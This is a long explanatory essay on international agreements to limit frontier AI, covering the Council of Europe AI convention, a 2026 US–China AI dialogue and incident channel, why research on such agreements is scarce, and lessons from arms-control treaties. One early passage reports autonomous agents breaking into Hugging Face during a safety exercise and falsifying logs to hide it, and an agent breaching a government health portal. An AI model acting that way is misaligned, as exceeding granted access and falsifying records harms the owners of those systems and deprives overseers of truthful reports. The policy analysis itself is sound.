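# International agreements on AI: why they are little studied and which questions they raise

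## What counts as an international agreement on AI, and what exists now

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is an understanding between two or more states about how they will develop, use or supervise AI systems. It may be a ratified treaty or a short statement that two governments publish after a summit. Promises that companies make to their own government, such as the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, are not international agreements, though they may become part of one.

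Much of the debate concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. According to *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025), only a small number of countries and large technology firms had the money and data to build such systems up to the end of 2024. Developers also need compute, the chips and computing work used to train or run an AI system. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations. People who think about agreements are interested in compute because chips and data centres are physical objects that a state can count or withhold, unlike an algorithm. A compute cap, for instance, would be an agreed limit on the operations used to train one system.

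People who want limits on AI worry about misuse, for example by someone seeking help with a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid. They also worry that developers may lose control of systems whose inner workings they understand poorly. Events in 2026 gave some support to this second worry. According to a Reuters report cited by the US broadcaster VOA, nearly 700 autonomous agents (programs that carry out tasks online without step-by-step instructions) running on models from the American company OpenAI broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. ThePrint reported that employees of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic have called for "pacing the frontier". Many advocates of limits are also concerned about future superintelligence, meaning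 AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks, and doubt that anyone could control it.

A state that slows its AI companies on its own loses growth and military advantage, and it still faces the dangers of whatever its rivals build. President Trump long argued that regulation would hold back American innovation and help China to lead (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the lead of American AI companies the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). On this reasoning, restraint makes sense only if rivals share it, which an agreement would have to ensure.

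### Forms of agreement

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, governed by international law, whatever its title. Signing a treaty usually signals only an intention to join it. For the treaty to bind a state, that state must ratify it, which in many countries requires a vote in parliament, and enough other states must ratify it for it to enter into force. States that have joined are called parties, and the rest are called non-parties.

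The US Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to consent to a treaty. Presidents often avoid this vote by making an executive agreement instead, either on their own authority or under an ordinary act of Congress. Under international law, an executive agreement binds the United States just as a treaty does, but it is easier to make and politically easier for a later president to leave.

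In a political commitment, governments state what they intend to do without taking on a legal duty. A government that breaks the commitment loses credibility but faces no legal claim. One example of such a commitment is from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Under tacit restraint, each side holds back for as long as it sees the other doing so, without even making a statement. The pause in nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961 came close to this. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union each announced a halt but signed no agreement, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

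The form of an agreement does not determine how much it restrains its parties. A treaty can require very little of them, and an unwritten understanding can keep states from testing a weapon for years. It therefore helps to consider an agreement's purpose separately from its form.

### Four aims

Most existing work on AI between governments is meant to harmonise civilian rules, so that companies face compatible requirements in different countries and citizens get comparable protection. Kerry and colleagues list recommendations from the OECD and UNESCO, voluntary codes from the G7, technical standards, and a network of government safety institutes. Other agreements limit military uses, for instance by requiring that a human approve an attack. A third aim is to share information on incidents, so that if a runaway AI agent attacks a government's systems, that government does not mistake it for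 a deliberate act by the country the agent came from. A fourth is to limit the development of frontier AI itself, through a compute cap, a ban on certain kinds of training or a pause under joint supervision.

Agreements with these different aims are easy to confuse, because news reports tend to call them all "AI deals" and one summit can touch on several. But a state could comply with every agreement on civilian rules, military use and incident notices and still train more powerful systems as fast as its chips allow. The main subject here is limiting the development of frontier AI. Agreements with other aims matter as precedents and possibly as first steps towards such limits.

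### The Council of Europe convention

The most formal agreement so far is a framework convention on AI with a civilian aim, which the Council of Europe adopted on 17 May 2024. The Council has 46 member states and is separate from the European Union. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) describes the convention as the first legally binding international treaty meant to ensure respect for human rights, democracy and the rule of law in the use of AI. It covers AI systems from design to decommissioning and takes a risk-based approach, which requires parties to consider carefully what harm a system could do. BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* explains that eleven non-member countries, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan, took part in the negotiations, and that any country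 may join.

According to Irish Tech News, the first signatories, in September 2024, were Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Norway, Moldova, San Marino, the United Kingdom, Israel, the United States and the European Union. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025, followed by Uruguay in September 2025, Armenia in January 2026 and Albania on 15 June 2026. China had not signed as of mid-2026.

Ratification has been even slower. The European Union ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, at a ministerial session in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). To enter into force, the convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, followed by a three-month waiting period. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a Council of Europe member. In mid-2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on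 Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* still listed no date of entry into force, including for the EU.

Article 3 of the convention matters for frontier AI because private companies build these systems. It lets each party choose whether to apply the convention's duties to private actors directly or to address the risks through "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database records that Ukraine chose the second option when it signed. Each party therefore has considerable discretion over how strictly it treats these companies, and could meet its duties on rights without capping any model's capability or compute.

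### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

An agreement to limit frontier AI would need the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. They held one round of talks on AI in May 2024 and then none for two years. In May 2026, after Trump visited China, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* treats this as the possible end of the freeze. The first session was held in September during the two countries' regular economic and trade consultations, a commerce ministry spokesperson said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng chaired it, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

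After Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September 2026, each government published its own list of results. The American list is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the fact sheet's passage on AI. The Chinese list is Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), where AI is seventh of the eight items.

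| | American text, from Stan | Chinese text, from Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
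| Incidents | Bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | Bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No mention of the term |

The two texts use different vocabulary but are nearly identical in substance. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the American title does not mean that the two governments have agreed to discuss superintelligence in the researchers' sense. Both texts mention exchanging views and communicating, but neither contains an obligation to notify or a limit on what either country may build. This is a political commitment in form, and its firmest part concerns incidents.

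The published wording on AI incidents also lacks detail. Before the summit, American officials had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that amount to national security threats, according to Stan. The published wording does not include this threshold. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what notice each side would give. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, investor Stephen Wu asked whether an "incident" means a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

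Specialists who spoke to VOA have proposed very different answers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, would use serious physical or economic harm as the threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks with AI, and thinks anything involving nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face would probably have met Triolo's test if the platform had been Chinese, but perhaps not Chan's.

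The United States and China have also not settled who would answer a call from the other side. Trade officials conduct the talks, but they do not evaluate AI models. Triolo points out that each government would first need a domestic rule requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and then technical staff to handle the notices. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes gaps in both countries. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 began a classified evaluation process focused on cyber risks, but the process is voluntary and several agencies are competing to lead it. China has at least nine ministries, agencies and networks with a stake in the matter, but no clearly empowered body to assess the risks of frontier AI.

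Deciding how much to disclose may be the hardest part. A government that warns its rival about an escaped agent also reveals something about the agent's abilities and how its developer lost control of it. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how the two sides protect such information. But if they disclose too little, the warning will not provide the reassurance the channel is meant to give.

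### What happened in November

Early in the month, Bessent told an American audience that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (quoted in Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and three accounts of what they said about AI followed.

The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI that "always remains under human control". It does not mention the incident channel. Bessent said the next day that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. Trump told reporters, also on 20 November, that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ noted that he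 gave no content, timetable or method. Bessent's version, which concerns military use, is the most specific. Trump's is the vaguest, but it is the only one that might one day cover the development of AI.

The formal exchange promised in both September texts is separate, and UDN reported that the two governments had scheduled it for 27 November. Reports up to 21 November therefore don't include any results from it.

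### Confidence-building, or the limit of the relationship

Supporters of the channel see it as a way to build confidence. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Sarah Godek and Karson Elmgren recommend a standing forum on AI risks and incidents that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the American and Chinese armed forces discuss safety at sea. They argue that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in attending. They also think the two countries should set up the channel before a crisis.

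Others think the September result is already about as much as the United States and China can agree on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that two competitors in that position have little to offer each other. A Brookings commentary considers even a "crisis management mechanism" with red lines on cyber operations and biosecurity too ambitious for the next phase, and proposes regular contact between technical experts instead. Chan calls an arms control treaty for AI, with agreed restraint like that which rivals have accepted on weapons, "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

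These positions partly overlap, since McGuire grants that dialogue can help both governments understand the risks and can serve as a confidence-building measure. They differ on whether that confidence would ever carry over from incidents to limits. The record so far gives the doubters some support. The 2024 talks lapsed for two years, and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that a new American rule restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. But within two months Trump went from warning that regulation would help China to announcing guardrails with Xi, which few would have predicted, though the announcement may come to nothing.

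As of 21 November 2026, no international agreement that limits the development of frontier AI is in force. Researchers have drafted such treaties, but no government has signed one.

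## How much research there is on such agreements, and why there is not more

People who work on AI policy often call international limits on frontier AI an under-researched topic. They are assuming that little research on such agreements exists, that there is too little for the decisions it would inform, and that more would improve those decisions. Each of these can be true without the others. A topic may have a small literature because nobody has to make a decision about it. Or the stakes may be high and the literature small, but more research wouldn't help because the obstacle is political will.

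Most of the relevant work belongs to AI strategy, the study of what states, companies and others should do about the arrival of very capable AI. Many people call roughly the same field AI governance. Agreements between states are one of its many subjects, so figures for the whole field are a poor guide to how much research there is on agreements.

### The record up to 2023

Researchers set out the main questions years ago. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, a research agenda from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, described scholarly attention to the AI revolution as "negligible" and devoted a section to avoiding or ending a race between states. The agenda describes four kinds of international body. The weakest would only set safety standards, so that everybody knows what counts as compliance. A body modelled on the World Trade Organization or the International Atomic Energy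 Agency would also check compliance, rule on violations and authorise states to impose sanctions. A stronger body could enforce the rules itself. The strongest would control the dangerous technology directly and hold a monopoly on it, as American planners in 1946 wanted an "Atomic Development Authority" to do for nuclear materials.

Dafoe then asked whether great powers would ever give up enough power to such a body, and what could make them more willing. He also asked what researchers could learn from the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, and from the work that led to the 1972 treaty limiting American and Soviet missile defences.

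He also conjectured that states are more likely to cooperate on AI if they see large gains from an agreement, trust each other, agree on what compliance means, can verify it quickly and publicly, lose little when the other side cheats, and have little reason to cheat themselves. Dafoe thought that AI compared badly with other domains on the last four conditions. He was more hopeful about the first two, partly because China and the West then had a relatively cooperative relationship by the standards of past arms races. American restrictions on chip exports to China since 2022 have made that relationship hard to maintain. The field had few answers to these questions in 2018, and Dafoe called for research to "identify and craft potential agreements".

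People in the field have made informal guesses about how many researchers study such agreements. One guess from 2022 was that organisations employed fewer than 20 people full-time on the broadest questions of AI strategy, of which agreements are only a part. A guess from 2023 put the whole community working on AI governance out of concern for long-term risks at about 100. The same source recommended that around eight full-time staff work on international safety agreements over the next two years, which shows how small an effort even someone interested in the topic had in mind. The eight did not include people doing work with many uses besides an agreement, such as developing technical methods for monitoring compute. Counting such work would make the field look larger, though still small.

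In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) found that political scientists had studied applications of AI more than the global rules for it. Existing studies of those rules mostly described them or gave policy advice, and few used theory to explain why states had adopted them. Meanwhile, the number of rules was growing. A Council of Europe inventory that Tallberg and colleagues cite lists 154 AI governance initiatives by national authorities between 2015 and 2021, and 166 by international organisations.

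To remedy this, Tallberg and colleagues proposed one line of research to map and explain global AI rules, and another to judge whether those rules are democratic and just. Their examples are mainly the EU's AI Act, the principles issued by the OECD and UNESCO, and talks on autonomous weapons. Theories about power and interests would also apply to a cap on compute, but research on this agenda would only indirectly help answer whether rivals could agree to one.

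International rules on AI might stop companies from moving to countries with laxer regulation, which would otherwise tempt governments to undercut each other. They might also stop states from racing each other to build powerful systems. In *AI governance and strategy*, a list of research agendas compiled after the EU had passed its AI Act, Barnard and Robertson write that most academic work on international governance has addressed the movement of companies, and only some has addressed racing between states. Neither had held a research post in the field, so this is an informed reading of the literature and not a survey. If they are right, researchers had paid less attention to racing between states, the problem that limits on frontier AI are mainly meant to solve.

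One exception was *Arms control for artificial intelligence* (2023), an article in a national security journal that considers both restrictions on computing hardware and rules for AI-enabled weapons. It concludes that arms control for AI would be difficult but might be feasible in some cases, and that early action could help prepare for it.

### Growth since 2024

More has appeared since then. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) deals with verification, the means by which one party gains confidence that another keeps the rules. The largest set of questions is in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. It lists about 400 open questions under four scenarios:

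- states build the means to halt dangerous AI development together, and eventually use them
- the US government races to build advanced AI and control it alone
- governments continue to regulate companies lightly
- states hold each other back by threatening to sabotage rival projects

Many of the team's questions in the joint halt scenario are practical, such as which compute governments would need to monitor once a halt began, how they could monitor the compute they know about, and what emergency plan they should have ready. The team says that many of its questions are still a step or two away from being well-defined projects, and it expects to make progress on only a small subset itself.

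The list is good evidence that much remains undone, but MIRI's team chose the questions in the belief that a halt is the most credible way to avoid human extinction. A reader who doubts this would want more questions about the downsides of a halt and might drop some about enforcing one.

Security scholars have also taken an interest in such agreements, though not necessarily in the traditional kind. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The contributors argue that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI and suggest new models, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian applications.

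The best record of the wider field's growth comes from GovAI, the research organisation that produced Dafoe's agenda. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its full-time staff grew from about 30 to 40 during 2025, its research team grew from 11 to 17, and its spending almost doubled to $11.9 million. Applications for its three-month fellowships rose from 9,700 to 18,000. The report gives both 74 and 81 as the number of fellows it took on.

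Very little of this growth seems to have gone into agreements. The report lists 28 publications and eight shorter outputs for 2025, and judging by their titles, none of them studies an agreement to limit frontier AI. The closest is a paper on how countries might share the benefits of AI, which could be one inducement to join an agreement. The other topics include biological risks, the labour market, the safety policies of AI companies, AI agents and the cost of data centres in the United Arab Emirates. GovAI also hosted a discussion of whether Britain could help to mediate between the United States and China, and its fellows choose their own projects, so some may have worked on agreements. But for 2026 it plans to emphasise risk management, threat modelling, American policy and economics.

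Nobody appears to have published a count of the people, papers or grants devoted to agreements that limit frontier AI. The available figures cover either a wider field or a single organisation. Judging by these figures, the amount of work on AI governance as a whole is no longer negligible, but the share that deals with limits between rival states still looks small.

### Small relative to which decisions

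Whether there is too little research depends more on whether governments have analysis to draw on for decisions they are likely to face soon than on how high the stakes are. If high stakes were enough, every subject connected with advanced AI would be under-researched, including many that compete for the same researchers.

Officials have some research to draw on for notices of AI incidents, since specialists have already offered several definitions and models for the US–China channel. The shortage looks more serious for limits on AI development. If officials wanted the "joint guardrails" that Trump announced in November to cover the development of frontier AI, they would have to decide what to restrict, how tightly, how to check compliance, and what each side would get in return. They could consult draft treaties and studies of verification, but they would find much less academic work on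 racing between states, if Barnard and Robertson's reading of the literature still holds.

One objection is that the decisions may never arise. Barnard is sceptical that international agreements on AI will matter much, and if he is right, the literature may be about the right size already. His list of questions is largely an attempt to find out whether he is right. For example, he asks why the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals worked so well, and how much difference the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made beyond what American and Soviet protection of allies would have achieved. Doubt about agreements is therefore a reason to do some research on them, though perhaps of a different kind from drafting treaty clauses.

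A modest effort would also be inexpensive. In 2025 GovAI spent about $300,000 per full-time staff member employed at the end of the year, including spending on fellows and offices. At that rate, eight researchers would cost between two and three million dollars a year. Even a small chance that their work improved a US–China agreement could justify this. The researchers' time is a more serious concern than the money. The field is small enough that eight capable people working on agreements would leave a noticeable gap elsewhere, for instance in the study of biological risks, where governments and companies already have decisions to make.

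### Whether more research would help

History gives some reason to think that research can help. Dafoe cites the political scientist Emanuel Adler, who traced how a community of American experts developed the idea of nuclear arms control and how it spread to governments, including the Soviet one. On Adler's account, these theorists gave negotiators a new way to see their interests, in which a rival's security could add to their own. This is only one case, and we cannot test what would have happened without the theorists, but it shows a plausible way for research to lead to a treaty.

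MIRI's team gives timing as another reason. It argues that even people who see no need for a halt today should want the world to be able to carry one out. States cannot build that ability quickly, so they would need to know where the relevant chips are and have legal powers and trained inspectors in place before political will appeared. Research done now would shorten the delay between a change of mind and a working agreement.

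Research could also help by showing that an agreement is a bad idea. The case for one depends largely on how hard it will be to keep very capable AI under human control. If it is very hard, states have a strong reason to accept burdensome limits. If it is manageable, they may do better to help the most careful developers stay ahead. A convincing answer to this question would affect the case for an agreement more than another draft treaty would, but the people who could provide that answer are mostly technical researchers who don't think of themselves as working on treaties.

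Adding researchers might still achieve little if they only did more of the same kind of work. Barnard and Robertson want more high-quality empirical research, such as statistical estimates of how much regulation reduces accidents in other industries. Tallberg and colleagues want studies that use social science theory. MIRI's team needs someone to turn its broad questions into projects. The field's questions are vague and intimidating, and Dafoe warned that newcomers can need several months to get up to speed. The most useful newcomers would probably be those who can break a question such as "would great powers accept inspections?" into parts that others can answer.

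### The belief that agreements are politically hopeless

Researchers might avoid the topic because they expect that no agreement will be reached. That belief is well documented, and Barnard and Kyle Chan of Brookings both hold versions of it. But nobody has documented how many researchers have chosen other topics for this reason, so this explanation for the gap remains a reasonable conjecture.

Political prospects can change faster than research can catch up, as Trump's turn towards guardrails in the autumn of 2026 suggests. Confident statements that China or the United States would never accept limits are also premature, because neither government has said publicly what it would want in exchange.

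Pessimism may also be self-reinforcing. If researchers stay away because agreement seems impossible, they leave undone some of the work that could make it more feasible. One of Dafoe's conditions for cooperation is a consensus about what an agreement should look like, and he thinks a simple and stable design makes that easier to reach. A good design can remove confusion about what the parties would be agreeing to, but it cannot make two governments trust each other.

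### Demand from rules that already exist

GovAI's report suggests an explanation that gets less attention, which is that the decision-makers GovAI exists to help may have little immediate need for this research. In 2025 GovAI answered a growing number of requests from companies writing safety policies and from public bodies writing rules. It expects much of its risk management work in 2026 to be about how companies can comply with new laws in California, New York and the EU. There is no international compute cap, so no company or ministry needs help complying with one.

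The evidence comes from one organisation, so it may not apply more widely. Still, the explanation is consistent with a field that has grown quickly while its work on limits stayed small. If it is correct, the gap should start to close once governments begin to negotiate and ask for advice. But advisers would then have little earlier research to draw on, when officials had the least time to wait.

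Researchers also lack cases to study. Barnard and Robertson say that researchers rarely measure how regulation affects accident rates because good data are scarce and natural experiments are hard to find. Those who study international agreements to limit frontier AI have even less evidence, since no such agreement is in force. They can study nuclear or environmental treaties, build theoretical models or design possible agreements. These methods are useful, but none gives the direct evidence that social scientists usually prefer.

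### A technology that moves faster than studies

A study of an AI agreement can go out of date before anyone uses it. GovAI's report gives an example from a related topic, the effect of AI on the risk of epidemics. Its researchers helped survey experts and found that language models had already crossed capability thresholds that the experts had not expected until after 2030. Assumptions about what an agreement should limit can also become outdated. Barnard and Robertson expect that chips may become less clearly the bottleneck in AI development, and that better algorithms or companies' finances may matter more. If that happened, detailed work on a compute cap would lose much of its value.

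So there is evidence of the speed, but not of its effect on which topics researchers choose. It is also a better reason to avoid certain questions than the whole subject. The number of operations at which a cap should apply may change every year, but questions such as how to organise inspections, who should have a vote, and what a state does when it suspects cheating change much more slowly. Dafoe's four types of international body still cover most of the options eight years later, although his remark about relations between China and the West has aged badly. Many treaties also let their parties update technical rules without renegotiating the treaty, so a good study of how to revise a limit could remain useful after any particular limit has changed.

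### Expertise divided between disciplines

Designing a compute cap requires knowing how training uses chips, how legal texts create duties, and how states have hidden weapons programmes from inspectors. Few people know all three. In 2018, Dafoe observed that building institutions to govern a population is a core problem of political science, and urged AI researchers to learn from political scientists and recruit them "rather than trying to reinvent good governance". He found that the application of such disciplines to AI was neglected. In 2023, Tallberg and colleagues, themselves political scientists, reported much the same.

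This is the best documented of the explanations, because people on both sides of the divide have described it. It is less certain that the divide accounts for the shortage of work on agreements. GovAI has done much to bring the disciplines together. Its director studied physics, mathematics and philosophy before taking a doctorate in international relations, and its board includes a political scientist who works alongside technology specialists. Yet its publications in 2025 were mostly about topics other than agreements. A mixed team evidently does not produce work on agreements unless someone also makes them a priority.

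The 2023 article on arms control for AI and the recent Perry World House papers also show that security scholars can study the subject when they choose to. The division of expertise probably affects how good the research is more than whether it gets done. For example, a security scholar may propose a limit that engineers could easily evade, or an engineer may design an inspection scheme that no government would allow in its data centres.

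### Leaving the text to negotiators

States may not need to know exactly what an AI treaty would say before they start negotiating, though people sometimes raise this uncertainty as an objection. Countries usually enter trade talks with a general wish for more trade and a list of industries they want to protect, and work out the final rules by bargaining. States that wanted to avoid nuclear war made separate agreements over several decades on testing, the spread of weapons and the size of arsenals. The Baruch Plan, which offered a comprehensive design at the outset, failed.

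The pandemic agreement that members of the World Health Organization began to pursue in 2021 shows the risk of negotiating without a shared goal. Members agreed early that they needed a binding instrument, but some wanted fairer access to vaccines and others wanted stronger health systems or supply chains. The resulting text covers many subjects with few firm obligations. On this view, the vital step is to agree on a goal, for instance that nobody builds superintelligence until there is good reason to think it safe. Work on detailed clauses can then wait, or be left to diplomats.

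Others reply that the objection is out of date, since drafts exist, including one from MIRI. Defenders of the negotiation view answer that no researcher's draft will determine what governments sign. A draft can show that a coherent set of rules is possible and expose problems that a general statement of goals conceals, but it cannot show what China would ask for in return for inspections, or what the US Senate would accept.

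The argument therefore applies to refining a treaty's wording, but not to most research. Negotiators can trade one demand for another only if they know which promises they could check, and they do not learn this by bargaining. In 1958, experts from both Cold War blocs met in Geneva to study how to detect nuclear tests. Their governments then opened talks on a ban, but disputes about inspections kept underground tests out of the 1963 treaty. AI negotiators would similarly need to know in advance what inspectors could learn about a training run without seeing a company's secrets.

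There is no direct evidence that researchers stay away because they expect negotiators to do the work. The case for leaving the work to negotiators is an argument about how to divide labour, and it is a guess that this explains why the literature is small.

### Leaving the work to later researchers and AI

More recently, some people have argued that many questions in AI strategy should wait, because there are more of them than researchers can handle and AI systems may soon do much of the research. They guess that capacity for this kind of work could be a hundred times greater in about five years, though it could plausibly take anywhere from a year and a half to fifteen years. If so, anything written now on a question that could have waited would add almost nothing. On this view, researchers should concentrate on decisions that somebody has to make before the extra capacity arrives.

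A critic of this argument replied with some simple arithmetic. Suppose a piece of work is worth V if nobody returns to the topic later. Let p be the probability that later researchers do more than a hundred times as much work on it, in which case today's contribution is worth at most about V/100. The expected value of doing the work now is then at most about

(1 − p) × V + p × V/100.

This comes to about half of V if p is 50%, and about 11% of V if p is 90%. Topics often differ in importance by more than a factor of two, so a 50% chance of later help should lower a topic's priority without ruling it out. The discount becomes overwhelming only when later help is close to certain.

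The same reasoning applies to dividing effort across a field. If the benefit of research on a topic grows with the logarithm of the total work done on it, each doubling of that work adds the same benefit, and the value of one more hour is inversely proportional to the hours already spent. The last hour on every topic then has equal expected value when effort is roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is the chance of later help, ignoring the small remaining value when that help does arrive. A topic with a 50% chance of later help would get half as much work as an equally important topic with no such chance, and one with a 90% chance would get a tenth. Even this is more than the minimal insurance that advocates of postponement had in mind.

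The two sides disagree mainly about how high p can reasonably be. Advocates think it can exceed 90% for some questions. They point out that someone living before the industrial revolution could have safely predicted that people would have far more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone reached the Moon. Critics accept this for a few topics but see many ways the help could come too late or not at all. AI may become excellent at engineering while remaining weak at conceptual or political judgement. Companies may keep the best systems for themselves. The answer may also be needed earlier than expected, because officials take time to absorb an unfamiliar idea.

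The case for postponing all research on agreements to limit frontier AI until AI can do it is weak. These agreements are meant to take effect before AI becomes dangerously capable, which may be about when it becomes good enough to do the research. Governments would also need time to negotiate, pass laws and train inspectors, and more ideas from AI would shorten only part of that. The argument for waiting has always excluded decisions that have to be made early.

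Some of this research could wait. Later researchers will very likely be better placed to work out how states should divide the wealth from superintelligence decades into a successful agreement. Whether governments should start recording where advanced chips go is a more urgent question, because companies are installing those chips now and each new data centre makes a complete record harder to reconstruct.

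## What past treaties can teach about AI agreements

Researchers studying how an agreement to limit frontier AI would work have to learn from agreements about other things, mostly weapons. Some compare a few treaties in detail. Others count features across many treaties, or use the length of past negotiations to forecast how long the next one will take. Reasoning from precedent in these ways can go wrong for several reasons.

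The argument that international inspectors could check data centres because they already check uranium plants works only if the two kinds of site are alike in whatever makes inspection possible. Both are large and expensive, which helps. But hidden chips are harder to find than hidden nuclear material, which gives off radiation that instruments can detect. Many other differences, such as what the sites produce, don't affect whether inspectors could find them.

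Researchers also need to study treaties that failed. Someone who studies only treaties that lasted might conclude that regular meetings helped them last, without learning that members of the failed treaties met regularly too. A past treaty is a useful guide to AI agreements only if whatever made it work is present again. If the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles because each could already destroy the other, we can learn little from their example about a technology in which one side still hopes to win.

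### Five regimes for dangerous technologies

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five arrangements for technologies with both civilian and military uses. For each, it describes the purpose, the powers, how members make decisions, and a case in which a member broke or undermined the rules.

| Arrangement | Powers | Decisions | Case of non-compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
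| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Inspects nuclear sites, reports violations to the UN Security Council | Board of 35 countries, with 13 seats for those with advanced nuclear technology | Iran's secret nuclear programme, exposed in 2002 |
| START treaties on US and Russian nuclear arsenals | Mutual inspections, satellite monitoring, data exchange | Joint commission, by consensus | Russia halted inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023 |
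| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons | Routine inspections, and short-notice ones that a member cannot refuse | Council of 41 countries, usually by a two-thirds majority | Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining in 2013 |
| Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of arms and dual-use goods | Information exchange, no inspections | Consensus of all members | Russia has blocked updates to the lists of controlled goods |
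| Biological Weapons Convention | Annual self-reporting, no inspections | Periodic conferences of the parties | The Soviet Union ran a secret programme with over 50,000 staff |

Wasil and colleagues' main lesson is that verification is essential. They think inspections were vital to the nuclear and chemical weapons agreements, and that the lack of inspections let the Soviet Union violate the biological weapons agreement for almost two decades. They also warn that consensus rules can cause gridlock, and that a treaty between two countries can break down when relations worsen for other reasons, as happened after Russia invaded Ukraine.

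Each of the five cases includes a violation, so the set is not limited to successes, but it contains only arrangements that states managed to conclude. Comparing them may help explain why some worked better than others, but not why rivals reach agreements at all.

The Iranian and Soviet cases mainly support the view that inspection powers help states to confirm a suspicion and act on it, wherever the suspicion came from. An Iranian opposition group first exposed Iran's nuclear programme, and two defectors revealed the Soviet biological weapons programme. The IAEA then sent inspectors to Iran, found violations and reported them to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors to send to the Soviet Union. A whistleblower at an AI company might raise a similar alarm, and the other parties to an agreement would then need somebody with the right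 to investigate.

Even a well-documented case can support opposite conclusions about how to design an AI agreement. States spent the 1990s trying to add a verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. According to Wasil and colleagues, it did so because American officials worried about companies' proprietary information and thought a cheater could still hide a significant effort in undeclared facilities. Someone designing AI inspections would make them less intrusive to address the first concern, but more intrusive to address the second.

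### When arms control has succeeded

In *Arms control for artificial intelligence*, Megan Lamberth and Paul Scharre draw on cases from papal bans on the crossbow to modern missile treaties. They argue that success depends on how desirable and how feasible an agreement is. Desirability depends on how states weigh a weapon's military value against its horribleness, which includes the suffering it causes and its effect on stability. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can obey it and tell if others do, and how many countries have to join.

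Their best illustration is the contrast between chemical and nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical weapons, but most states have given up chemical weapons, while the nuclear powers have kept their arsenals because nothing else gives them the same power over an opponent. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a longer study by the same two researchers for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, makes the general point that many successful agreements restrict weapons that are not particularly effective. The ban on permanently blinding lasers has held partly because armies may still use lasers that dazzle people temporarily.

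This makes the long list of successful bans less encouraging for AI. Many militaries regard AI as a "game-changing" technology, so it belongs with the weapons that states have been least willing to give up. Lamberth and Scharre were also writing about military uses of AI. A limit on developing frontier AI would also require its parties to give up commercial benefits, which bans on types of bullets did not.

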